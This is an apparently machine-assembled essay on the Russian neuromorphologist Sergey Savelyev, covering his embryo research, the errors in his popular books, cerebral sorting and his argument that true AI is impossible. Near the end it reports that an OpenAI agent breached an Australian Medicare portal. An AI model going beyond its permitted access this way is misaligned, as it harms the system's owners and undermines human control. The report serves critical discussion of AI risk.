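# Reception and criticism of Sergey Savelyev's views on brains and AI

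## Who Savelyev is and how he reached a large audience

Sergey Savelyev, born in Moscow in 1959, is a Russian biologist who specializes in neuromorphology, the study of the structure of brains and nervous systems. He has worked at the same Moscow research institute for four decades. People outside his field know him from popular books and recorded talks, in which he explains love, laziness, politics and genius through brain anatomy. He holds that true AI, by which he means a machine that thinks as a human brain does, is impossible, and that the threat from AI is a myth. Several Russian scientists and science popularizers, including contributors to Antropogenez.ru, a popular-science website on human evolution, accuse him of factual errors and pseudoscience.

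Savelyev's laboratory work and his popular work need to be judged separately. Much of what he brings to his popular work is the authority he earned in the laboratory, and people who know only his talks cannot easily tell which of his claims come from his research.

### The laboratory work

Savelyev studied biology and chemistry at a Moscow teachers' institute, worked at the Brain Institute of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences, and moved to the Institute of Human Morphology in 1984. The morphology institute is now named after A. P. Avtsyn and is part of the Petrovsky National Research Centre of Surgery.

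His main subject there has been the development of the human brain in its first weeks. For example, Savelyev, Proshchina and colleagues studied 18 human embryos in *Morphogenetic Activity of Human Brain Neuroepithelium During Early Neurulation* (2025). Neurulation is when a flat plate of cells along the embryo's back folds into the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Pathologists had recovered the embryos during autopsies of women aged 19 to 27 who had died in accidents. The embryos come from a collection that Savelyev's laboratory has been building since May 1984.

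Earlier researchers had mostly reconstructed this stage from thin stained slices. Savelyev and colleagues dissected the embryos and photographed them whole under a low-power microscope before slicing them. In the whole embryos they saw ridges that nobody had described before. The folds at the head end of the plate double, then briefly become three, and within hours the extra ones vanish. They suggest that these temporary structures help give cells information about their position in the future brain. They acknowledge that this is a guess. They did no experiment on what the ridges do, and they ask for a study with more embryos. The finding is hard to check because, by their own account, the ridges do not show up in slices, and whole human embryos of this age are very scarce.

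The paper builds on a 2002 monograph, *Стадии эмбрионального развития мозга человека* (Stages of Embryonic Development of the Human Brain), in which Savelyev split the standard stages of this period into ten finer ones. In *Патология эмбрионального морфогенеза головного мозга человека* (Pathology of the Embryonic Morphogenesis of the Human Brain), a paper for a session of the Russian Academy of Medical Sciences, he reports that he could produce predictable malformations in animal embryos by reversibly changing how neighbouring cells act on one another. His explanation is that channels in the cell membrane respond to physical force and the cell uses them to detect its position. *Evolution of Amphibian Embryonic Brain Morphogenesis*, an abstract of his from 2020, is also about how the embryonic brain takes shape, in this case in amphibians.

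Savelyev also published a stereoscopic atlas of the human brain in 1996, a textbook on the comparative anatomy of vertebrate nervous systems in 2001 and a 400-page *Атлас мозга человека* (Atlas of the Human Brain) in 2005. More recently, he was one of eight contributors to a digital successor to these reference works. Proshchina, Dryomin and colleagues present it in *Информационно-справочная система по развитию мозга человека* (An Information and Reference System on Human Brain Development) as a way to gather scattered data on how the brain matures before birth.

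All this is ordinary specialist science, and two outside reviewers assessed the 2025 paper. The work establishes Savelyev as a working anatomist with unusual material, but it doesn't address intelligence, talent or computers.

### A mammoth and five geckos

Two projects brought him an audience beyond specialist journals. In August 2010 a mummified woolly mammoth, soon nicknamed Yuka, was found in Siberia. Its brain was the first mammoth brain recovered from permafrost, and it was still the only one when Live Science published *In photos*, which shows pictures of the brain from Savelyev's institute.

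Biographical summaries name Savelyev (also spelled Saveliev) as head of the group that began work on a mummified mammoth brain in 2013. He is the second of six authors on the scientific paper, *The mummified brain of a pleistocene woolly mammoth (Mammuthus primigenius)* (2015), after his institute colleague Anastasia Kharlamova. The researchers examined the roughly 39,000-year-old brain by eye and by X-ray tomography, and compared it with magnetic resonance scans of three African elephant brains. They estimated its weight at between 4,230 and 4,340 grams. It closely resembled a living elephant's brain in general shape and in most of the parts they measured, from which they infer that the mammoth brain probably had the elephant brain's specialised features too. A sample of one mammoth and three elephants allows little statistical analysis, but the claim is modest and the specimen was unique.

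The second project went badly, and brought him far more press. In the summer of 2014 Russia launched the research satellite Foton-M4 with five geckos, four females and a male, for an experiment Savelyev ran on how near-weightlessness affects mating, the adult body and embryo development. The geckos were meant to spend 60 days in orbit, but the space agency, Roscosmos, brought them down after 44, and all five were dead. As The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Sex Geckos 'Died Together in Space but Weren't Mummified'* (2014), Savelyev told journalists the day after the landing that the geckos had died within hours of one another, two or three days before he spoke. He dismissed a story that they had come back as frozen mummies, saying that mummification takes at least a month.

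In Interfax's *Biologists reluctant to continue gecko experiments till space hardware is reliable* (2014), Savelyev blamed the life-support equipment, probably a sudden change of pressure or temperature, though he said he did not know exactly what had failed. He suspected that the real cause would never become known, and said he might return to such work once engineers had learned to build the hardware. The Moscow Times called this a "tirade" about the management and funding of the space programme.

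Three weeks later, the institute responsible for the mission's biology reached a different view. Vladimir Sychev, who supervised the biological work, said in Interfax's *Geckos killed by unknown space factor* (2014) that his colleagues could not determine why or when the geckos died. Geckos on the ground had survived the same conditions, so he presumed that temperature, humidity and air were not to blame.

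This does not quite refute Savelyev, because a control experiment can only repeat known conditions. Interfax had reported a break in the satellite's telemetry about a week before the landing, so a short fault might have gone unnoticed. But his case rested on how the animals looked the morning after they reached him, before the autopsies were finished. He told reporters that the cause was a technical failure well before the evidence could support that conclusion.

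### What the popular books claim

Savelyev's main popular books are *Изменчивость и гениальность* (Variability and Genius, 2012), *Нищета мозга* (The Poverty of the Brain, 2014) and *Церебральный сортинг* (Cerebral Sorting, 2016). *Возникновение мозга человека* (The Emergence of the Human Brain, 2010), an earlier and longer book, falls somewhere between these and the monographs, and is the one that Antropogenez.ru reviewed at length. The Moscow publisher Vedi released all four, as well as the 2002 monograph and the 2005 atlas, so buyers cannot tell from the imprint whether a book is popular or scholarly.

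*The Poverty of the Brain* best shows his manner. A Bulgarian translation, *Нищетата на мозъка* (2023), follows the Vedi edition of the same year. Savelyev opens by saying that he wrote the book because of humanity's inexplicable narcissism. He thinks people admire their own minds even though reason is a rare by-product of an animal driven mostly by food, sex and rank, which he calls instinctive-hormonal behaviour. He also argues that human groups have bred themselves through harsh selection within the species, which produced people whose brains let them live among strangers and share food with them. The drawback, in his view, was enormous variation between individual brains. The other two titles follow from this claim about variation. One ties exceptional talent to individual differences in brain structure, and the other proposes cerebral sorting, the use of a high-resolution scanner to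 judge a person's abilities from that structure.

The first chapter presents the physiology as a series of "paradoxes", the central one about energy. Savelyev writes that a brain working at full capacity takes 38% of the body's oxygen and 25% of its food, that it can usually keep this up for two or three weeks at most, and that it therefore seeks out idleness and rewards it with pleasure. He argues that hard mental work can counteract this by improving the brain's blood supply. His evidence is a 1925 comparison by an anatomist named Gindtse of the brains of a Moscow mathematics professor and a former coachman. The blood vessels in the professor's brain had almost ten times the surface area. But the two men must have differed in many ways besides mathematics, and the few poets and professors Savelyev adds are not enough to rule out those differences as the cause.

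Other passages in the chapter are closer to comedy. He traces communism to the nerves of Karl Marx's gut. He mocks office brainstorming by claiming that ten people doing it for five hours form half as many new nerve connections as one idler does in fifty hours on a sofa. This works as a joke about meetings, but it has no basis in physiology. Both sides put in fifty hours in total, and he doesn't explain why the group would form half as many connections.

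Savelyev thinks functional brain scans, which locate mental activity by tracking blood flow or a radioactive tracer, have as little scientific value as IQ scores. He objects that blood vessels differ from person to person, and that nobody has checked the areas that light up in a scanner against the cell structure of the same people's brains after death. This is a natural objection for an anatomist, and it helps explain why cerebral sorting relies on brain structure rather than activity. Later in the chapter, he claims that people gain no new nerve cells after birth, and he lists the creation of artificial intelligence alongside stem-cell repair of the brain as pursuits that require minimal knowledge and a belief in miracles.

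### How many people follow him

Savelyev's talks circulate on YouTube through the channel SavelyevMozg, his publisher, the outlet Познавательное ТВ (Educational TV) and interview shows. There is no reliable, dated figure for his total audience. Adding up the views would not produce one, because reposts count the same talk, and often the same viewer, more than once. The press also took an early interest in him. In July 2010 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* ran an interview with him under a headline to the effect that a person's weight in society depends on the weight of the brain.

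The publication history of his books is firmer evidence of an audience. The copyright page of *The Poverty of the Brain* lists the years 2014, 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2023, which means that Vedi reissued it every two or three years. *Variability and Genius* reached a second edition in three years. In a note to the second edition of *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev remarks that enough readers had wanted to dig about in their own brains to justify a reprint, and that their letters had made him clarify some of his vaguer hints. The number of readers can't be estimated without print runs, but the reissues do show lasting demand.

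There was also demand for the book in Bulgaria, where the Sofia publisher Iztok-Zapad issued it in paperback and hardback as number 34 of a series. The series also includes the economist Thomas Piketty on equality, the Russian political thinker Alexander Dugin, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s book about Anthony Fauci. The publisher thus placed it among books for people who like large and combative theories of society, hardly any of which are about neuroscience.

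Rayko Popov, who translated the book and wrote its preface, gives the clearest account of what admirers see in Savelyev. Popov praises the combination of thorough research with humour that extends to sarcasm and even cynicism, and the courage to challenge dogmas thousands of years old. Popov also predicts that the book will attract some readers and repel others, but leave nobody indifferent. A translator's preface is partly an advertisement, but the qualities Popov praises are easy to find in the text: Savelyev is funny, flatters nobody, and attributes many human failings to a single physical cause.

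In the preface, Popov calls the book's genre "strictly scientific" as well as entertaining. But near the end of his introduction, Savelyev says that the book is a purely personal view and that he does not claim it is completely reliable.

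## Criticism of his claims about the brain, and his answers

Savelyev's remark that *The Poverty of the Brain* is only a personal view is a fair defence against some accusations but not others, so it matters which accusation a critic makes. A factual error is a statement that the published evidence contradicts. Overreach means drawing a conclusion that goes beyond one's evidence or field, though the conclusion may still be true. Pseudoscience means presenting claims as science while shielding them from the tests that science requires. This is a much more serious charge, and proving a factual error is not enough to establish it.

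Alexander Sokolov, one of the critics and the editor of Antropogenez.ru, published a popular guide to pseudoscience in 2017, *Ученые скрывают?* (Are Scientists Hiding Something?). In a passage mocking people who redate ancient history, he dates the eruption that destroyed Pompeii to AD 62, the year of an earlier earthquake. Vesuvius buried the town in 79. He also writes that leading journals publish most of the papers they receive, but the most selective ones reject more than nine in ten. These are plain mistakes, but they don't make the book pseudoscience.

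### The critics at Antropogenez.ru

Antropogenez.ru mostly publishes popular science, including a catalogue of fossil finds, a dictionary of anthropology, and a section where experts answer questions. Its menu also has separate headings for criticism and "obscurantism". The site's scientific editor is Stanislav Drobyshevsky, an anthropologist at Moscow State University who has studied human brain evolution using endocasts (casts of the inside of fossil skulls).

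The site's main criticism of Savelyev is a long and scathing review of his 2010 book, *The Emergence of the Human Brain*. Drobyshevsky wrote it with a science journalist whom some accounts call Sergey Sokolov. They probably mean Alexander Sokolov, since he edits the site and works closely with Drobyshevsky. The general criticism of Savelyev's books is that they contain many factual errors and wrong conclusions.

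Drobyshevsky is well placed to judge this book. Brain tissue almost never survives in fossils, so anyone who writes about the brains of extinct human ancestors has to work from skulls, endocasts and the dating of finds, which is Drobyshevsky's field. Savelyev's laboratory work is on embryonic tissue, and he would have the advantage on the folding of an embryo's neural plate.

The two critics are not independent, though. In his guide, Sokolov thanks Drobyshevsky for editing it and for much of what he knows, so any agreement between them about Savelyev counts as roughly one opinion.

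The harshness of the review is a poor reason to dismiss it. Sokolov makes this point in general terms when he advises separating what a critic asserts from how he puts it. He gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who cut deaths from childbed fever by making staff disinfect their hands. In 1861 and 1862 Semmelweis sent furious letters to leading European obstetricians and called one professor a murderer, but he was right about disinfection.

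### Checking the physiology

The review concerns the 2010 book, but anyone can check individual statements in *The Poverty of the Brain* for factual errors in the same way, since Savelyev makes several definite claims about physiology there.

Savelyev's central "paradox" is that a brain at full capacity uses 38% of the body's oxygen and 25% of its food. The usual figure for an adult is about 20% of the oxygen that the body uses at rest. Hard thinking redistributes blood and fuel among brain regions, but it raises the brain's total consumption by only a few per cent, far too little to reach 38%. The two figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The body uses oxygen to burn food, and a litre of oxygen releases about the same amount of energy whichever fuel it burns, so an organ that takes 38% of the oxygen should use close to 38% of the energy from food.

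Much of the chapter depends on this error. Savelyev explains laziness as the brain's defence against the enormous amount of energy that thinking uses. People do tire of mental work, but if thinking hard uses only slightly more energy than daydreaming, energy use can't be the main reason.

His claim that people gain no new nerve cells after birth is also wrong as it stands, though it is close to a respectable position. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether the adult hippocampus, a region important for memory, makes new neurons. Sorrells and colleagues gave the sceptics their best evidence in *Human hippocampal neurogenesis drops sharply in children to undetectable levels in adults* (2018), but even they found many young neurons in the hippocampus of infants and a few in older children. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also keeps adding cells during the first year of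 life. The question was still open for adults in 2018, and in 2025 Dumitru and colleagues reported dividing precursor cells in the hippocampus of some adults, which is evidence against Savelyev's claim for adults too.

Savelyev makes a different sort of mistake when he concludes from real limitations of functional brain scans that they have almost no scientific value. His points about blood vessels and missing tissue checks are fair, and specialists have made other serious complaints, especially about the statistics. But Logothetis and colleagues (2001) recorded electrical activity in the visual cortex of monkeys during scanning and found that the blood signal tracked it. Surgeons also use such scans to find out which side of a patient's brain handles language.

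### When a specialist leaves his field

Sokolov gives a plausible account of how good scientists come to do this. Modern research demands narrow specialization, so an expert on fossil rodents may know ancient apes only superficially. Outside the specialty, a scientist is less able to tell what is doubtful and relies on the same half-remembered information as everyone else. But the audience still trusts the doctorate. Sokolov adds that taking up pseudoscience outside the main job may not harm a scientist's professional work at first. On this account, Savelyev's sound papers on embryos are not evidence against his critics.

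Writing outside one's field is acceptable in itself, but Sokolov argues that the writer needs someone from that field to read the text. He is not an anthropologist, yet he wrote a book on human evolution. For the chapter on dating methods, he worked from a detailed monograph, then sent his draft to Yaroslav Kuzmin, a dating specialist in Novosibirsk. Kuzmin returned it the same day, covered in corrections. The draft had no gross errors but many small ones, such as placing the first use of uranium-series dating in the 1950s instead of the 1960s.

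That standard seems right for Savelyev's popular work too. A physiologist would have quickly questioned the 38% figure, and a statistician would have cut the comparison of the professor and the coachman, without either needing to dispute his knowledge of anatomy.

### Can a scanner sort people by talent?

Cerebral sorting is Savelyev's most ambitious proposal. Sokolov lists Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, among the sincere believers in a false science. Gall thought that the outer shape of the skull reveals a person's mental traits. Comparing Savelyev to him is a little unfair, because Savelyev wants to examine the brain itself, and brain structure is related to ability. The proposal deserves a proper test, which it would have to pass on several points.

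First, the scanner has to resolve the relevant structures. Anatomists divide the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into fields according to how its cells are layered. The sheet is a few millimetres thick, and most of the cell bodies are 0.01 to 0.03 millimetres across. An ordinary hospital scan is made up of blocks about a millimetre wide, each containing tens of thousands of neurons. In 2024 the French Atomic Energy Commission released images of living people's brains, taken with an exceptionally powerful magnet, that showed details of 0.2 millimetres in slices a millimetre thick. Each block in those images still contains a few thousand neurons.

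Finer images exist, but only of dead brains, so they can't be used to assess job applicants. For *BigBrain* (2013), Amunts and colleagues cut the brain of a 65-year-old woman into more than 7,400 slices and assembled a three-dimensional model with a resolution of 0.02 millimetres, which is close to what an anatomist would want. A lower resolution might be enough for a scanner if the borders between fields showed up in a coarser signal, as a few of them already do.

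If the engineers solve this, someone must still show that the size or layout of particular fields predicts particular abilities. Brains from famous people are weak evidence, because the anatomist knows whose brain it is and can look for something unusual. In a fair test, researchers would measure the brains and commit to their predictions before finding out how well the people play chess or do mathematics.

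The trial would also have to separate talent from practice. Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned trainee London taxi drivers before and after the years they spent memorizing the city's streets. At the start, the researchers found no difference in brain structure between the trainees who later qualified and those who failed. By the end, only those who qualified had gained tissue in the back part of the hippocampus. Scanning only qualified drivers would have made the effect of training look like inborn talent, and scanning the applicants would not have predicted who would qualify.

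Large studies find a weak link between brain structure and general ability. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), Cox and colleagues compared scans and test scores from about 29,000 middle-aged and older people. Total brain volume correlated with general intelligence at about 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Brain volume can therefore statistically account for just under 8% of the differences in intelligence, a share found by squaring the correlation.

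A rough calculation shows that brain size would be little help in finding exceptional people. If brain volume and test scores both follow a bell curve, the ten people with the largest brains out of a thousand would include, on average, only 0.5 of the ten highest scorers, compared with 0.1 for ten people picked at random.

The correlations are weaker for individual regions. Marek and colleagues pooled data from about 50,000 people for *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022). The typical correlation between one brain measure and one psychological trait was around 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Small studies had often reported much stronger correlations because chance inflates the results that look worth publishing. Awkwardly for Savelyev, measures of brain activity generally correlated more strongly with traits than measures of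 structure did, and combinations of many measures correlated more strongly than single measures.

He could reasonably reply that these scanners are too coarse to show the fields that matter, so the big studies don't refute cerebral sorting at the level of cells. But nobody has yet shown that the finer structure predicts any better, so the proposal remains without evidence.

Even an excellent test would mostly pick out people who aren't gifted, because exceptional talent is rare. If 10 people in 1,000 had some gift, and a scan correctly classified 90% of them and 90% of everyone else, it would identify 9 gifted people and wrongly label 99 others as gifted. No existing scan comes close to this accuracy.

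| | Gifted | Not gifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reports a gift | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Scan reports no gift | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 people flagged, 9 have the gift, or one in twelve. For even half of the positive results to be correct, the scan could wrongly flag no more than about 9 of the 990 people without it, an error rate below 1%. Repeating the scan would help little, since it would measure the same anatomy and repeat most of the same mistakes.

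A test like this could still narrow a search if teachers then gave all 108 people a chance to show what they can do. Using it to decide who gets that chance would mostly select the wrong people, and the gifted person it missed might never discover their ability.

On the evidence so far, it is fairer to call cerebral sorting overreach than pseudoscience. Savelyev proposes to sort people by a relationship that nobody has established, but an experiment could prove his claim wrong, which counts in its favour. The charge of pseudoscience would fit if the idea's defenders treated every failed prediction as proof that the scanner wasn't yet good enough.

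### The VRAL anti-prize

The word "pseudoscience" was applied to Savelyev most publicly in 2018, through the "Honorary Academician of VRAL", a mock award whose name puns on the Russian for "lied". The organizers announced ten nominees that September.

Accounts differ on what he received. In one, he became the honorary academician, which would mean that he won. In another, he became only a "corresponding member", a lower rank borrowed from real Russian academies. The second account relies on a headline in the newspaper Novaya Gazeta that names Oleg Epstein as the winner. Epstein is known for "release-active" medicines, which critics regard as homeopathy.

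The lower rank fits that headline better, but Epstein also figured in a separate mock award the same year. In its 27 February issue, the newspaper at trv-science.ru (2018) introduced him as the main "hero" of an anti-prize from the Ministry of Education and Science for the most harmful pseudoscientific project. A report that Epstein had won "the anti-prize" could therefore refer to either award. VRAL's organizers did single Savelyev out for ridicule in 2018, but it is unclear whether he won.

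Whatever Savelyev's exact rank, the VRAL award adds little to Antropogenez.ru's own criticism, because the site's team runs Scientists Against Myths, the series of public forums that the award belongs to. The award does show that his reputation among Russian popularizers was poor enough to make him an obvious candidate. Sokolov tells people who ask "and who are the judges?" to look at whether the judges' remarks are justified. By that standard, the objections to Savelyev might be justified, but the title doesn't strengthen them.

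### How far his answers go

Savelyev's broadest answer is the disclaimer in *The Poverty of the Brain*, which warns readers that the book may be unreliable. This somewhat weakens the charge of pseudoscience, since he is not quite passing the book off as established science. It does not defend the oxygen figure, whose accuracy does not depend on whether he calls it personal.

Sokolov criticises this kind of defence. He thinks that authors who call themselves amateurs are often protecting themselves against criticism, and that they then preach like gurus while the audience forgets the disclaimer. His example is the novelist Boris Akunin, who called himself a dilettante writing history for dilettantes, while the publisher's blurb promised readers the chance to learn how things really were. Because Savelyev is a professor, few readers will treat his statements about the brain as those of an amateur.

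Savelyev has a more substantial answer to why anyone should look at anatomy at all. He argues that human brains vary greatly and that functional scans are a poor guide to the differences. The variation is real, but he also needs evidence that particular structural differences go with particular talents, in people whose abilities the anatomist did not know beforehand. A stronger case against functional scans would not provide that evidence, because structure could be an even worse guide.

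Savelyev's note about readers' letters shows that he revises his books, though the change it describes clarified a vague hint rather than correcting a mistake. In these passages, he does not answer Drobyshevsky's review point by point, or defend the oxygen figure or the predictive power of cerebral sorting.

Savelyev can write more carefully than this, as he and his colleagues did about the embryonic ridges. The claim that a scanner could identify talent has far larger consequences for living people and needs at least as much caution.

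## His argument that true AI is impossible, and the objections

Savelyev's case against AI in *The Poverty of the Brain* is short and scattered through remarks in the opening chapter. He revised some chapters between 2014 and 2023, so a given sentence could date from any of those years. The 2023 edition still dismisses AI, although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022.

Savelyev holds that creative thinking depends on growing new connections between nerve cells. A brain that has no time to grow them, he says, can only run faster through solutions it already has, which reduces it to a "primitive computer". Nerve cells also need support cells, a blood supply, a flow of fluid and protection from the body's own immune system to work. He concludes that projects for "neuroelectronic" computers are abstract, and his remark about AI and miracles is based on this reasoning.

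The published criticism of Savelyev, including the Antropogenez.ru review, concerns his brain science. The objections to his view of AI are therefore general ones that apply to anyone who infers the limits of computers from brain anatomy. There is no exchange with a named critic of his AI claims, but his book suggests how he might answer some of the objections.

### Two meanings of "true AI"

In this passage Savelyev writes simply of "artificial intelligence", but everything he requires of it is something a living brain has.

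Two other Russian scholars define AI by what it can do, without mentioning neurons. In a 2018 talk, *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза* (The Prospects of Artificial Intelligence and Penrose's Theorem), A. D. Panov of Moscow State University called it an autonomous artificial device capable of intellectual activity. He contrasted this with "instrumental intelligence", a person thinking with the help of a calculator, a database or a pencil. In *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (The Task of Creating Artificial General Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness, 2021), the philosopher D. I. Dubrovsky similarly defined general AI as a system that approaches the functional capabilities of natural intelligence.

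A machine that proved theorems by a process unlike anything in the cortex would be intelligent by Panov's definition but not by Savelyev's. Savelyev is free to use the narrower meaning, but it makes his conclusion nearly true by definition, because no ordinary computer works like a brain, however capable it is. Readers can therefore infer very little about what computers will be able to do from his claim that true AI is impossible.

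Nobody has built a machine that thinks as a human brain does, and Savelyev gives reasons why it would be hard, but his anatomical arguments don't prove that true AI is impossible, even in the narrow sense. In *К вопросу о различии между искусственным и естественным интеллектом* (On the Difference Between Artificial and Natural Intelligence), published in the journal *Biophysics* in 2020, the physicist V. A. Namiot considered the related question of whether a system that runs on algorithms could, even in principle, model the behaviour of natural intelligence. He offered some informal arguments about existing systems, but wrote that nobody could yet answer the question with mathematical rigour.

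### Growing connections and changing weights

Savelyev writes that each neuron normally forms two or three new synapses, or contacts with other cells, every day, and that prolonged hard mental work can raise this to four or five. He estimates the gain across the whole cortex at about 23 billion extra contacts, which he calls an enormous creative potential. Other contacts continually break down, and he regards this constant rebuilding as the basis of memory and thought.

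Part of this is well supported. Xu and colleagues (2009) trained mice to reach for food and saw new spines, the tiny outgrowths that receive synapses, appear on neurons in the motor cortex within an hour. But brains also learn by strengthening existing connections. Bliss and Lømo (1973) sent short bursts of electrical pulses along a pathway into the hippocampus of anaesthetized rabbits, after which the pathway transmitted signals more strongly, sometimes for hours.

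Artificial neural networks also learn by changing the strength of connections. For example, a single artificial neuron might be connected to two sensors in a house, one on the door and one that detects movement. Each sensor sends a 1 when it detects something and a 0 when it doesn't. The neuron multiplies each signal by a number called a weight, adds the results, and rings an alarm if the total is at least 0.5. With both weights at 0.6, either sensor can set off the alarm by itself.

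Now suppose the owner wants the alarm to ring only when both sensors respond. A simple training rule is to subtract 0.1 from a sensor's weight each time that sensor causes a false alarm by itself. After two false alarms from each sensor, both weights are 0.4. With the wiring unchanged, one sensor now produces 0.4, which is too little to ring the alarm, while both together produce 0.8, which is enough.

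Large networks have billions of weights. During training, a program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. A 2024 lecture at St Petersburg Polytechnic, *Может ли супер-вычислитель стать цифровым мозгом* (Can a Supercomputer Become a Digital Brain), describes the whole resulting network as the program, with no separate program for each neuron.

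Software can imitate the growth of connections that Savelyev cares about. A connection with a weight of 0 passes nothing on, so raising its weight to 0.2 has the same effect on the calculation as adding a new connection. If growing connections makes creative thought possible, he would still have to explain why physical growth works and simulated growth doesn't.

Savelyev can still point to a real difference between brains and AI models. A person's synapses keep changing for life, while developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so the model learns nothing permanent from a conversation. But it can use what it has read in the conversation, or in notes it has saved, to handle a problem that wasn't in its training. Developers can also resume training at any time.

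AI specialists readily accept that brains and neural networks differ. Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI system design at ITMO University in St Petersburg, told RT in September 2026 that the neural networks behind AI's current successes have little in common with the brain, despite their name, in *Учёный Кугаевских: нейросети имеют мало общего с мозгом* (Scientist Kugaevskikh: Neural Networks Have Little in Common with the Brain). Other researchers do try to create AI by copying biological brains, an approach called neuromorphic computing. Kugaevskikh said that it has had some success but that few people outside the specialism use it. He thought a project to digitize a fly's brain and nervous system could teach people more about brains than about AI and might be most useful in medicine.

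Savelyev is right that today's neural networks don't closely resemble a brain. But if the most successful AI systems borrow so little from the brain, engineers don't need to copy one, and the difficulty of copying one is no reason to think they will fail.

### What a neuron needs to stay alive

Savelyev describes one requirement, life support, in the most detail. Glial cells feed neurons, insulate them and remove their waste. They also help form the barrier that keeps the immune system out of the brain. Without it, he says, the body would treat the brain like a splinter in a finger. He therefore argues that recreating neurons would be useless without recreating the glia, a network of fine blood vessels and an independent flow of cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid that surrounds the brain and fills its cavities.

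The general point is sound, but some of the numbers are not. He says each neuron has between 10 and 1,300 glial cells. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted the cells in the brains of four men and found about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, a ratio of roughly one to one. One glial cell can serve several neurons, so his figure could only work as an average if he counts the same glial cell many times.

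His figure for cerebrospinal fluid is off by much more. Savelyev writes that all the water in the body passes through the tissue that makes this fluid in 5 to 12 hours. An adult produces about half a litre of the fluid a day, and a 75-kilogram man contains around 45 litres of water, so it would take about 90 days.

Correcting these figures doesn't change the argument much, because neurons do need all this support. But a computer has no neurons to feed or to protect from an immune system. It needs electricity and cooling, which engineers know how to provide. The requirement is an obstacle to building a thinking machine out of living cells, which most AI developers don't plan to do.

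"Abstract" is too strong even for systems that use living cells. In Melbourne, Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. The electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. Within five minutes the cultures kept the ball in play for longer. Other neuroscientists objected strongly when the researchers called the cells "sentient", and the cultures played badly and were far from being a mind. Still, this was a working neuroelectronic system, and the cells survived without blood vessels because they sat in a nutrient solution.

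This part of the argument also sits in some tension with the book's main theme, that the human brain is poorly suited to hard thinking. A computer doesn't tire or seek idleness. If he is right about what holds people back, there is reason to expect machines to overtake them at some kinds of intellectual work.

### Can a machine find anything new?

Savelyev's phrase "primitive computer" comes from a passage about stimulants. He argues that drugs can't speed up the growth of connections, so they reduce creative thought to something like working through combinations in chess, with the brain listing existing solutions more quickly. He concedes that completely new solutions may also turn up, but no more often than in a normal brain.

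He is talking about people and uses the computer only as a comparison, but the comparison is poor if he means computers in general. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Many ripples can meet at one point and make a very sharp peak, but only briefly, so a wave should be less sharply peaked when averaged over time. The conjecture gives the exact size of this reduction.

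Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the conjecture for waves in two dimensions in 2020, but nobody had proved it in general. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models found a general proof on 18 October. The next day the proof was ready in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional version only in 2025.

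The models can't have picked this proof from a list of existing solutions, because no solution existed. They surely used ideas from human mathematicians, and someone who agrees with Savelyev could call this recombination. But every human mathematician also uses other people's ideas, and people still call the results new. If "recombining" means retrieving an existing answer, the proof is a counterexample, and if it means building something from known methods, it also describes most human discoveries and doesn't separate people from machines.

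The proof doesn't show a machine thinking as a brain does, so it doesn't refute Savelyev's claim in that sense. But if "true AI" means a machine that performs intellectual work, his claim is false, because proving an important conjecture that had been open for 35 years is intellectual work.

While Savelyev argues that true AI is impossible, some Russian mathematicians now worry about its power. In Vitaly Tseplyaev's *«Небезопасное отродье»* ("Unsafe Spawn"), published in the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* in late November 2026, the mathematician Alexei Savvateev warned against letting AI become all-powerful. The article opens with the question of whether AI will kill science as people know it, which would make little sense if computers could only list old solutions.

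### Danger without a brain

Savelyev also holds that the threat from AI is a myth. In his passage on AI in *The Poverty of the Brain*, he discusses whether it can exist but not whether it is dangerous. To conclude that AI is no threat because true AI is impossible, he would also have to assume that only a machine that thinks like a person can do serious harm, and there are good reasons to reject that assumption.

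An AI system can breach a data portal whether or not it thinks as a human brain does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software, breached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

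One breach with minor effects is weak evidence about catastrophes, and someone could accept the whole account of it and still consider a machine uprising far-fetched. HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising* reports that the view at a Moscow seminar was similar. It held that people don't need to worry about an uprising just yet, but that badly trained AI in important fields, and attempts to control people's lives with it, could soon be a real threat. In October 2026, the neurobiologist Pavel Balabanov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned that AI errors in scientific experiments could affect later research. A wrong result can mislead other scientists whether or not the system that produced it understood anything.

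Harm can also come from the data an AI system has access to. Vasily Popkov, who leads a laboratory for implanted brain–computer interfaces at Moscow State University, told RT in September 2026 that AI already works with data that may be dangerous. Savelyev's objections about glia and growing synapses don't address how somebody might use that data.

Kugaevskikh doubts the danger of AI on better grounds than anatomy. In October 2026 he told RuNews24 that AI can already handle a wide range of tasks and form strategies, but that it is still too early to fear superintelligence because these systems hallucinate, or make things up, and don't set goals. In December he told RT that leading developers' fears of losing control of AI had little basis.

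This position is more serious than Savelyev's because it concerns what the systems do, and new evidence can count against it. The Medicare breach counts somewhat against it, since a system can cause trouble without choosing its own goals, by taking a harmful route to a goal that a person has given it. In September, RT summed up another of Kugaevskikh's interviews with the phrase "I see the goal, I don't see obstacles", which suggests he is aware of the problem.

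## His place in the Russian-language debate about AI

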